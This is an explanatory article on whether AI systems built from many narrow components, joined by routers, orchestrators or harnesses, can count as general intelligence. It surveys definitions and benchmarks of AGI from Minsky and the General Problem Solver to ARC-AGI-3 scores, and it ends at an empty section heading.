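# Whether systems built from many narrow components count as general intelligence

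## What is a system built from narrow components?

Some AI systems handle many kinds of task by combining several programs, each of which does well at only a few. For example, an assistant that takes questions in plain English might send chess positions to the chess engine Stockfish, arithmetic to a calculator, and protein sequences to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes into which proteins fold. The assistant can handle all three kinds of task, but each program handles only one, and none is generally intelligent. People disagree about whether the whole system could be, and about whether adding a thousand more programs of the same sort would help.

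*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. Its narrow column, for systems with a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", includes calculators, Stockfish and AlphaFold. Calculators are at the lowest performance level, for software that is not AI, while Stockfish and AlphaFold are at the highest, for systems that outperform every human. A program that performs well still counts as narrow unless it also has breadth, meaning that it reaches a stated level of performance across a wide range of tasks. AI systems that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, belong in the general column and are called artificial general intelligence (AGI).

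That term spread after the researcher Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book in 2005, though the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) distinguishes narrow from general systems by how they handle a change of task. A narrow system cannot apply what it has learned in contexts very unlike the ones it has seen, and a person usually has to reprogram it for even a small change. People routinely use what they have learned on one task to do or learn another, which is called transfer. On this view, the assistant's range matters less than how it handles a request outside that range, such as one about backgammon.

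A component is a part that takes an input and returns an output, such as a trained network, a calculator or a database. It is narrow if it performs well only on a limited, specified set of tasks. A composite system is several components joined so that people can use and judge them as one system. The components need something to connect them, such as a router, which picks the component that should receive each input, or an orchestrator, which also divides a task, passes results between components and combines them.

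A harness is the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and memory and lets it call other models. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) lists four things a harness must have: a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes the result; tools for acting on its surroundings; a way of managing which text the model sees; and at least one control that works even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. In an older use, the word means software that runs a system through a benchmark and records the score.

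### One general method or many small ones

In August 1956 the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, produced the first mechanical proof of a theorem. All its methods and knowledge were specific to propositional logic (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992, *In Pursuit of Mind*). Many of the group's students applied similar techniques in other domains. Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted a single system that could model human behaviour across many domains, and in 1957 they began the General Problem Solver, or GPS. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *GPS* gives its aim as a program that could solve any problem, given a suitable description.

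GPS shows why that last condition matters. It had a core, which held the method, and a separate task environment for each kind of problem, which supplied the objects and operations. The core compared the present state of the problem with the goal, looked for an operation that would reduce the difference, and set up a smaller goal if it could not apply that operation immediately. One version came with two task environments, one for symbolic logic and one for a river-crossing puzzle about missionaries and cannibals. Although GPS used the same method for every problem, a person had to write a new task environment for each new kind.

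Newell wrote in 1962 that a problem solver should be "a single personality, wandering over a goal net". In *Examining the Society of Mind*, Singh (2003) contrasts that remark with the experience of Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert at MIT in the late 1960s. They and their students were building a robot that would look at a structure of children's blocks and copy it. The robot needed hundreds of small programs, with names like Move, See and Grasp, and no single way of seeing was good enough. Minsky (1996) recalled in *Smart Machines* that one program would look for the edges of an object and fail because some edges were hidden and others were only decoration on the surface.

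Minsky turned the experience into a theory of mind in *The Society of Mind*, published in 1986. In its opening chapter, *Prologue*, he proposes to make a mind out of "many little parts, each mindless by itself". He calls these parts agents, but they have little in common with today's AI agents, since each is about the size of a small subroutine. The most common kind, the K-line, only switches on other agents. It reactivates a set that worked together on an earlier problem, so that the mind starts the next similar problem in a state that was useful before.

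Narrow programs were easier to build than to combine. Minsky described a field with programs that played chess, proved theorems or read printed characters, and none of them could do another's job. Some people proposed fusing them, but nobody had a good idea how, and in 1996 Minsky still thought it almost impossible to get any two AI programs to cooperate. *The Society of Mind* was his attempt to solve this problem. Singh notes that few people have tried to build much of it. One obstacle was communication, because Minsky and Papert thought most agents were too simple to understand one another's languages. Newell kept working on the inflexibilities of the early programs. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), that work led in his last decade to Soar, another single system meant to serve for the whole mind.

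### Six ways of joining parts

Modern engineers still face Minsky's difficulty. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on large language model (LLM) agents, points out that a system can have all its modules in place and still lack a structure that coordinates them over time. The usual structures range from loose collections of easily replaced parts to a single network.

| Kind | Parts trained together | What passes between parts | What selects the next step |
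|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | None | The user's text, or values extracted from it | A router with a fixed list of destinations |
| Pipeline | Usually none | Each part's output, as input to the next | Code written in advance |
| Orchestrator | Usually none | Subtasks one way, results the other | The orchestrator, during the work |
| Team of agents | Usually none | Messages, files and whole jobs | Each agent, within its share |
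| One model with tools | The model only | Calls to tools and their replies | The model |
| Mixture of experts | Router and all sub-networks | Numbers inside the network | A learned router, for each piece of input |

The imaginary assistant works like a switchboard, and AI21 Labs built a real system along these lines. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) describes a router that sends each question to one of a set of modules, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a small specialised language model. A question that fits no module goes to a large general-purpose language model. The system does slightly more than a switchboard, because one module's answer can also go on to another module. The developers train each module separately, and when they add one they retrain only the router, which takes little compute.

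Most of the effort went into getting the right values to the calculator. "I lost one ball" describes a subtraction without naming it. Karpas and colleagues trained their system to extract numbers and operations from single-digit problems only, then tested it on numbers of up to nine digits. It scored 100% on addition at every length. GPT-3, a language model that did the arithmetic itself, scored 80% with three digits and 9% with five. The calculator system did worse on other kinds of unfamiliar problems, scoring 16% on numbers written as words after training on numerals, and 48% on division after training on addition. All of these errors came from what the rest of the system passed to the calculator.

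In a pipeline, a programmer sets the order of the steps beforehand, so no part of the system has to work out what to do next. Each step works on the output of the one before, and ordinary code can check the output between steps. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* gives the example of writing marketing copy and then translating it.

With an orchestrator, that choice happens during the work. In the design that Anthropic documents for developers, a central language model breaks the task into subtasks that nobody specified in advance. It gives each worker the original task, a description of its subtask and any extra context, then combines the results. This suits jobs like changing a large program, where the number of files to edit depends on the request. But the workers are also language models, and can all be the same model with different instructions, so few if any of the system's many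 parts are narrow.

Anthropic uses "agent" to mean a system in which a language model directs its own steps and its own use of tools, but *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition. In a team of agents, each directs its share of the work, and no single part needs to hold the whole plan. This is close to Eric Drexler's picture of advanced AI as a collection of services. According to *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026), agents can start subagents, hand jobs over, or have the harness send work to a different model.

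A single model with tools can look much like a system of narrow components from outside, but the model makes every choice. *Large Language Models Are Neurosymbolic Reasoners* (2024) describes a language model that plays text-based games with four tools, for calculating, sorting, looking up facts and navigating. Calling a tool counts as a move in the game. When the model looks up a clean brown shirt, the knowledge base returns that the shirt should be in the wardrobe, and this result becomes the model's next observation. Goertzel would count a language model joined to Wolfram Alpha, a calculation and knowledge service, as a language-model system, provided the model coordinates the two. If the model were one of several equal components, the system would need another name.

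A mixture of experts is the most tightly integrated arrangement. It is one network in which a learned router activates only some sub-networks for each piece of input. The name is misleading because a sub-network performs no task on its own, and it takes experiments to find out whether it has a recognisable speciality at all. Karpas and colleagues also call their modules experts, but their calculator still works when disconnected from the rest of the system. *Revisiting Minsky's Society of Mind in 2025* (suthakamal, 2025) treats mixtures of experts as a working form of Minsky's idea. The likeness seems thin, because Minsky's agents could each use a different kind of process, whereas the sub-networks normally share one design and one training run.

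### What is being judged, and for what?

People who argue about whether systems built from narrow components are general tend to mix up three questions: which object they are judging, what "general" means, and whether the components are narrow.

The choice of what to test can change a score greatly. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at maximum reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in a standard harness, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 98.6% in a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI objected in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that it neither trains nor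 deploys its models that way. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI held that a benchmark always measures the setup along with the model, and that ARC Prize replied that a standard setup keeps the comparison fair. Both positions are reasonable, because OpenAI was judging a composite system while ARC Prize was trying to judge one component of it.

Programming benchmarks show the same effect. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% with one harness and 12% with another. The test had only 50 tasks, so the model solved roughly one task with the first harness and six with the second, which is too few to make the ratio reliable. Still, a conclusion about a model does not necessarily apply to the system built around it.

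"General" may refer to breadth, the ability to learn, or inner organisation. ARC Prize uses the second sense when it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Gubrud partly used the third, since his definition included rivalling the human brain in complexity. Morris and colleagues reject tests of inner organisation and ask for breadth together with some ability to learn. The assistant with a thousand extra programs might do well on breadth, but it would not learn, because an engineer would have to add a program and retrain the router for each new kind of question. Someone who cares about inner organisation might reject it regardless of its scores.

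The components of such a system may not all be narrow. Many composites of 2026 contain a large language model as the orchestrator, a worker or a fallback, because language models supply the common language that Minsky's programs lacked. In 2023, Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT as general, at the lowest level of AGI. Goertzel disagreed at the time, arguing that such models handled only the sorts of task found on the internet, a vast but closed scope. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games now counts against his view, although ARC Prize does not call the model AGI.

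In one advanced setup, ARC Prize also observed the model writing its own narrow programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a maze solver, a combat solver and a patrol solver. Because a broadly capable model wrote these narrow components, the system's success is not evidence that narrow components can produce generality by themselves.

A cleaner test would need a composite with no general part, but the router is hard to keep narrow. A simple router could recognise chess notation, arithmetic symbols and strings of amino-acid letters. Every part of the assistant would then be narrow, but the assistant couldn't help someone who typed "I lost one ball". A router that can handle whatever people type needs wide knowledge of language and the world, so much of the system's generality would already be in the router.

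## Is a system general if it performs well on many kinds of task?

Under several definitions, a system's generality depends only on what it can do. These definitions work well for composite systems because examiners can test a system on many kinds of task and count how many it does well, without working out how much of the ability is in the router and how much is in the programs it calls. But examiners disagree about how to combine the results and which tools the system may use during the test.

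### Siri, Alexa and Mechanical Turk

Morris and colleagues compared nine earlier accounts of AGI and drew up six principles for a good definition. The first is to judge "capabilities, not processes". Like Alan Turing, they separate what a machine can do from whether it thinks, and they consider its abilities easier to measure and more useful for predicting its effects. Under this principle, an AGI need not be conscious or reason as people do. They say in a footnote that this focus could change if better methods of studying the inside of networks make it practical to measure processes.

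"Levels of AGI" rates a system's performance by comparing it with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, it would compare a system's written English only with that of literate, fluent adults. A system is Competent at a task if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult, and Expert if it reaches the 90th percentile. A Competent AGI has to be Competent at most cognitive tasks, though it can be superhuman at some and poor at others. This rule doesn't limit how many programs a system can contain, so one built from narrow programs could qualify in principle.

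Morris and colleagues classify Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant as narrow systems at the Competent level. In 2023 each of these assistants had a set of skills, such as setting timers, playing music and reading out the weather. Morris and colleagues don't explain the choice, but two parts of their definition support it. First, a narrow system may perform a whole set of tasks if the set is clearly scoped, so an assistant with many skills is still narrow if someone can list them all. Second, a general system must also perform metacognitive tasks, which involve handling its own knowledge and limits, such as learning a new task and knowing when to ask a person for clarification or help. A smart speaker might ask for clarification about which of two Annas to call, but only because a programmer foresaw the problem.

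On this reading, the speakers are in the same position as the assistant with a thousand extra programs. They cannot learn, and some other definitions equate general intelligence with the ability to learn.

Amazon Mechanical Turk is a website where customers pay people small sums for short online jobs, such as labelling photographs or transcribing receipts. Morris and colleagues class it as general, but not as AI. The workers and the website's software together form a composite system that can take on almost any desk work and learn new kinds of it. It can do so because each worker is already generally intelligent, and the software connecting them does very little.

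The Mechanical Turk entry suggests that Morris and colleagues are willing to rate a composite as one system, since Mechanical Turk has nothing else to rate. Together with the placement of smart speakers, it also suggests that they don't think a large collection of skills amounts to generality. They describe all their placements as approximate until someone builds a standard benchmark. The grid has no entry for the hardest case, a system whose parts are all narrow but which can learn new tasks as a whole.

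Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, prefer a scale to a pair of columns. Above zero it has five degrees of generality:

| Degree | What the agent can do | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo, which plays Go |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks | Waymo's driverless car |
| G.3 | Several domains that need different mental abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
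| G.4 | Most domains of human mental work | None |
| G.5 | Every human mental task | None |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets a higher rating than ChatGPT-3.5 for autonomy, effect on its surroundings and complexity of goals, but the same rating for generality. This fits the view that tools mostly help a system do more within domains it could already handle, though the comparison isn't controlled because the underlying models also differ.

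The scale rates the imaginary assistant with its chess engine, calculator and protein program oddly high. Stockfish alone is G.1, but the assistant works in several domains that call on different abilities, so by the wording of the scale it is G.3, the same as ChatGPT. This is because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention failure to transfer only in their description of G.1, and for the higher degrees they count domains. An engineer can therefore move a system up two degrees by joining G.1 programs together, even though none of them has learned to transfer anything.

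### Ten abilities and a percentage

Measuring generality by counting domains requires a list of domains. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on test scores. The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score.

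| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

People score a model by judging whether it can do each described kind of task, using whatever tests are available. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this method because a company can train a model on a fixed set of questions. Many of the tasks are easy for people, such as recalling the grocery list from an earlier conversation. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories because it could not keep new information from one session to the next.

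Developers can work around such a gap by putting a whole codebase or months of correspondence into the text that the model reads each time, or by letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", because they use a strength in one area to compensate for a weakness in another, which makes the system look more general than it is. Long inputs are expensive to process, and the researchers expect the method to fail on work that builds up over days or weeks. Search makes up for unreliable recall of facts, but it also hides the system's lack of any memory of its own experience.

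Hendrycks and colleagues object to search because fetching a fact is no substitute for having learned it. They don't object to every composite that gets an ability by adding a part, and they suggest that a real long-term memory might itself be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as new experience comes in. By their standard, a composite with a memory component that stored experiences and used them unprompted should earn the points.

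Newer models have no published scores on this framework. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, gives a 50% chance that some system will score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later added that newer models had made him more confident.

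Other measurements show that the leading models of 2026 still perform unevenly across tasks. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists results for GPT-6 Astra that range from 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, to 41.4% on AutomationBench. Tests differ in difficulty, so this gap doesn't measure the model's unevenness exactly. Comparisons between models are more informative. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee of the research group Epoch AI ranks Astra first overall with an index score of 166, but on software engineering it scores 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. A router that sent mathematics to Astra and programming to Fable should therefore outperform either model alone.

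The AGI Society warns against crediting one system with what several have done. Its example is OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model generated the proposed proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. Producing the proof therefore shouldn't count as one of Astra's abilities. It counts as an ability of the two models together only if they worked as one system, and a list of results doesn't show whether they did.

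### Whether tools count

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also use ten headings, but take them from cognitive science more broadly. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, depend on several basic faculties working together.

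In this procedure, examiners first give the system a wide range of private tasks that it cannot have seen in training. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those people the system beats in each of ten faculties, without combining the results into a total score. According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the human median in even one faculty would probably struggle with some ordinary work, however well it did in the other nine.

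Burnell and colleagues also chose to test the whole system, including its built-in tools and modules, because developers often keep the inner workings secret and the parts may be impossible to separate. Even if an examiner could isolate the model, its results would be a poor guide to how well the product people use performs. They add that the human brain has specialised parts too. On this approach, a composite system can be a candidate for general intelligence, and the search tool that Hendrycks and colleagues treat as a contortion is one of its parts.

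Burnell and colleagues admit that their choice has drawbacks. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures its ability to search, not its memory. A model also seems to become more intelligent whenever someone builds a better harness for it, which is like deciding that a person has become more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They say the people in the comparison group should at least have the same tools.

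Giving people the same tools changes what the test compares when the system is a composite of narrow programs. A person with access to Stockfish, AlphaFold and a calculator would have little trouble choosing among them. The specialised work would come out the same on both sides, so any difference in the scores would come from how well the person and the system's router coordinated the tools.

Changing the harness can affect a model's score more than changing its reasoning effort. On the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none, in a harness that preserved its hidden state between requests. It scored 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard harness. News reports often confused the two set-ups. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the most widely shared comparison put Astra's best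 score of 99.9%, from the harness that preserved its hidden state, beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the standard harness.

ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses. When Astra wrote its own programs for the games, ARC Prize describes the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because its human players had no such help. Labelling the scores this way seems better than always evaluating the model alone or always evaluating the whole system, because someone choosing a product needs the whole system's score, while someone studying the model needs to know how much of that score remains without the harness.

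### Penalties for uneven scores

With an ordinary average, a strong ability can make up for a missing one. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% and still be unable to form a single lasting memory, and they recommend publishing the full profile beside the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to build the problem into the total itself. His formula is the generalised mean:

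Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores in the n domains, and the exponent p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down much more. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so Fourati uses the geometric mean there, the nth root of the product of the scores. A system with scores of 90 and 10 gets 50 from the ordinary average, 30 from the geometric mean and 18 from the harmonic mean. Fourati's final measure is the average of Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1.

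On this measure GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. Hendrycks and colleagues now give GPT-5's original total as 57%. Fourati notes that the lower figures are close to the models' results on some hard reasoning tests. GPT-5 scored about 10% or 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. These two matches are weak support for the measure, because other tests would have given different numbers.

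Another, more technical weakness is that much of the penalty for a missing ability depends on an arbitrary constant. A single zero would make the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth of full marks. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using one hundredth instead would raise it to about 39%, although the model's memory would be no better.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to treating intelligence as a flat list. He compares it to a biological species, whose typical features occur together because factors such as shared ancestry and breeding keep them together. General intelligence would then be a set of abilities plus whatever keeps them working together when conditions change. He also criticizes how Hendrycks and colleagues score intelligence, because equal weights imply that slowness is as serious as being unable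 to remember anything new, and because a single test can't distinguish a lasting ability from one that is gone the next day.

His answer to the first complaint doesn't work very well. He proposes weighting each human ability partly by how closely it is related to general intelligence, with illustrative weights of 14% for reasoning and 6% for speed. But the weight for storing long-term memories falls from 10% to 7%, even though the lack of this ability is his main example of a disqualifying fault. With these weights, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to about 64%.

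The second answer is more useful. Reynolds would test a system again after a delay, without its outside supports, to check whether its pattern of strengths and weaknesses had held. He would also teach it something, check in a later session whether it had retained it, and measure whether it corrected its own mistakes over repeated attempts. A switchboard of fixed programs should do well on the first test, since Stockfish will play as well tomorrow as it does today. It would fail the test of lasting learning unless one of its parts could store what the examiner taught it.

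Reynolds applies this to a single model because he wants to know what it can sustain on its own. Outside tools raise the question of whether they extend the model's abilities or substitute for missing ones. His approach would exclude ten models joined by a router, but his reasons for testing stability apply equally to them.

### Ten specialists and a router

Suppose there are ten programs, one for each ability on Hendrycks and colleagues' list, and each scores 100 in its own domain and 0 in the other nine. A router always sends each question to the program for its domain. The table compares them with GPT-5, using Fourati's figures.

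| System | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist alone | 10 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| All ten, with a perfect router | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All ten, with a router that is right 90% of the time | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 0 |

Ten equal scores have the same mean whatever the exponent, so the joined system also gets full marks on Fourati's measure. He defends the measure by pointing out that human abilities depend on one another; reasoning, for example, relies on working memory. But the formula uses only the ten final scores, which don't show whether any ability depends on another. It therefore penalises a system with gaps in its abilities but doesn't detect whether the system's parts are integrated.

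Someone who judges by capabilities alone could reply that the joined system deserves its score of 100. If it can do everything on the list, how it does so shouldn't matter. That reply holds if the list is complete, but a list with one heading for each ability may leave out tasks that need several abilities at once.

The imperfect router in the table shows how much such tasks matter. If a question sent to the wrong specialist always gets a wrong answer, the system scores 90 in every domain, which looks both strong and balanced. But some tasks have several steps, such as reading a chart in a scanned report, calculating a growth rate from it and writing a paragraph about the result. The chance that the router makes all three hand-offs correctly is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. With ten hand-offs, it is about 35%. To finish a ten-step job nine times out of ten, the router would have to be right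 about 99% of the time at each step.

These figures assume that the errors are independent and that no part of the system detects them. If the system could always detect a misdirected question and try once more, each hand-off would succeed 99% of the time and the three-step task about 97% of the time. An examiner can therefore look for error checking by testing the steps separately and then together. If the score for the whole task is close to the product of the scores for its steps, the system probably isn't checking its work.

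Examiners would have to report the result of the three-step task separately, because an average would obscure it. If the task replaced one of the ten domains, the ordinary average would fall only from 90 to 88, and the geometric mean would also be 88.

However, tasks with many steps won't expose every system that only routes questions to specialist components. A perfect router can make three correct hand-offs as easily as one, if it can pass each result to the next component. Examiners also need questions that no single component can answer and that can't be split into separate questions for each.

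Some of the tasks that Hendrycks and colleagues list test integration better than others. In the dual n-back test, a person watches a series of images while listening to a series of sounds and reports when either repeats an earlier item. People judge the two series separately in the usual version, so a vision program and a hearing program could pass together without exchanging any information, even though the test appears to require integration.

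Questions about films are harder to divide among narrow programs. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of asking who, in *Wicked*, took credit for making another character levitate. The viewer has to see what happens, hear who claims to have done it, and connect the two. A switchboard that sent the film to a single program would not get both pieces of information, since a vision program would miss the claim and a speech program would miss the event. An orchestrator could pass by comparing reports from both programs. It would then have demonstrated an ability that neither program has, which is what a defender of composite systems needs to show.

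Another of their examples is looking at someone and saying the name she gave yesterday. To do this, the system must have stored her face and name together when she introduced herself, before anyone asked about either.

Burnell and colleagues want examiners to test every combination of senses and to use many tasks that isolate one faculty. Isolated tasks are a sensible way to find a system's weaknesses, but they are the easy ones for a composite system, because the examiner has already done the sorting that the router would otherwise have to do. Their two combined faculties are a better test. For example, working out that a friend who says "I'm fine" is upset requires combining her words, her tone of voice and some knowledge of her week.

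An engineer could respond by adding a specialist for each combination. Ten domains make 45 pairs, 120 groups of three, and 1,013 combinations of two or more in all, each needing its own program. These programs would handle only the combinations the engineer had thought of, so the examiner should keep secret which ones the exam will test. The exam should also include requests too vague to assign to a specialist, such as a photograph of a half-finished chess game with the message "Is this any good?" The sender might mean the position or the hand-carved pieces. A router with a fixed list of destinations would pass the picture to Stockfish, while a system that can detect missing information would ask which the sender meant.

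## Must a general system be able to learn tasks it was not built for?

An engineer who knows what an exam covers can write a program for each part of it, so many people define general intelligence by how a system handles tasks that nobody prepared it for. The psychologist H. Woodrow called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity". By that definition, a system with a fixed set of skills is not intelligent, no matter how many it has.

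*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) traces the disagreement to the founders of AI. Marvin Minsky wanted machines to do things that would take intelligence in a person, while John McCarthy wanted them to do tasks they had never seen before. Both ideas are still in use. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight notions of generality in machine learning, distinguishing the ability to do many predefined tasks from the ability to be trained for any task.

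The choice affects how examiners should test a system. In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2014) recommends testing specialised systems on their tasks and general systems on what they can learn. He notes that researchers were tiring of "a big-switch approach", in which a program recognises the task and switches to the solver for it. The imaginary assistant uses this approach.

### Universal intelligence

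Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter boiled some 70 definitions down to an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, then turned that phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything it has seen and done so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
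- μ is an environment, a rule that produces the agent's next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.

Each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight. An environment that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence.

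In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, a player who keeps count will notice and change the guess, while a program that always guesses one will keep losing. The formula covers the fair game and all the biased ones, so it gives higher scores to agents that learn quickly, even though it has no separate term for learning.

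Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a very low score on Legg and Hutter's measure. Chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue scores little in any other. Legg and Hutter calculate that a crude program would score higher if it kept a table of which actions had led to rewards after each observation.

The formula also has no term for how an agent works inside. Legg and Hutter say they would accept even a gigantic table of ready-made answers if it performed well enough. A composite system could therefore score highly if its parts covered enough environments. In principle the number of parts could be finite, since the weights have a finite total and a large enough finite set of environments accounts for nearly all of it.

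But the environments are not labelled, so the router would receive only observations and rewards. Many environments start in the same way, so the router would have to rule out possibilities as evidence came in to pick the right specialist, which is a form of learning. The highest-scoring agent, a theoretical one called AIXI, does this for every computable environment at once. A composite that scored highly would need a router that did something similar, however narrow its other parts were.

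Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test hard to build. An examiner could generate random programs, use them as environments, and weight the results by program length. The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. If a different weighting gave chess much more importance, Deep Blue would score higher without playing any differently.

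### Bought skill

Legg and Hutter give a system credit for whatever it does well, including anything its engineers wrote into it. Chollet, who designed the original ARC puzzles, thinks this is a mistake. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The total score is an average over a chosen range of tasks, weighted towards the tasks people value. Priors are the share of the shortest good solution that the system contains when it starts. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while practising. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the system must still work out, given what it started with and the simplest program that handles all the practice examples.

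Suppose a system starts with a tenth of the solution to a new card game, gets another four tenths from practice, and has to work out the remaining half. Its skill is multiplied by the generalisation difficulty divided by the sum of priors and practice, which is 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 1. Now suppose a composite system already contains the shortest program that plays chess to the required standard. Its priors are 1 and its generalisation difficulty is about 0, because there is nothing left to work out, so chess adds almost nothing to its score, however well it plays. The same is true of each program if an engineer installs 1,000 of them for different tasks.

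Chollet says developers "buy" skill in this way. When an engineer solves a problem and writes the solution as a program, the intelligence is the engineer's. He compares the program to the ink and paper of a written proof. Hernández-Orallo makes the same point about Deep Blue, saying it was really the research team that defeated Kasparov.

Developers can also use large amounts of data to make a system skilled at a task. OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet points out that with enough data, even a program that looks up the most similar past situation and repeats the stored action could master any video game.

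Chollet distinguishes two kinds of generalisation. System-centred generalisation is the ability to handle something the system has not met before. Developer-aware generalisation is the ability to handle something that neither the system nor its developers have met before. An image classifier that recognises a new photograph of a cat shows only the first kind, since its developers expected photographs of cats. Chollet reserves the word "generality" for systems that can handle entirely new tasks across the whole range of human experience.

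Some researchers accept that learning matters but doubt that intelligence consists only of learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, treats efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) points out that a deployed system doesn't have zero intelligence just because it has stopped learning. Legg and Hutter raise a similar problem when they ask whether a young child, who learns quickly but makes mistakes that an adult would avoid, is more or less intelligent than the adult.

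Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. His argument is strongest as a warning against assuming that a system skilled at one task could learn others. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, so the skill is evidence that the same person could learn other things. The skill of the chess program Stockfish is not evidence that it could learn anything else, and the same is true of a thousand programs like it. This difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants a good chess partner.

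A test of learning can also be too narrow. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), adding training data does little to satisfy Chollet's definition, but his tests may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle.

### Generality without much capability

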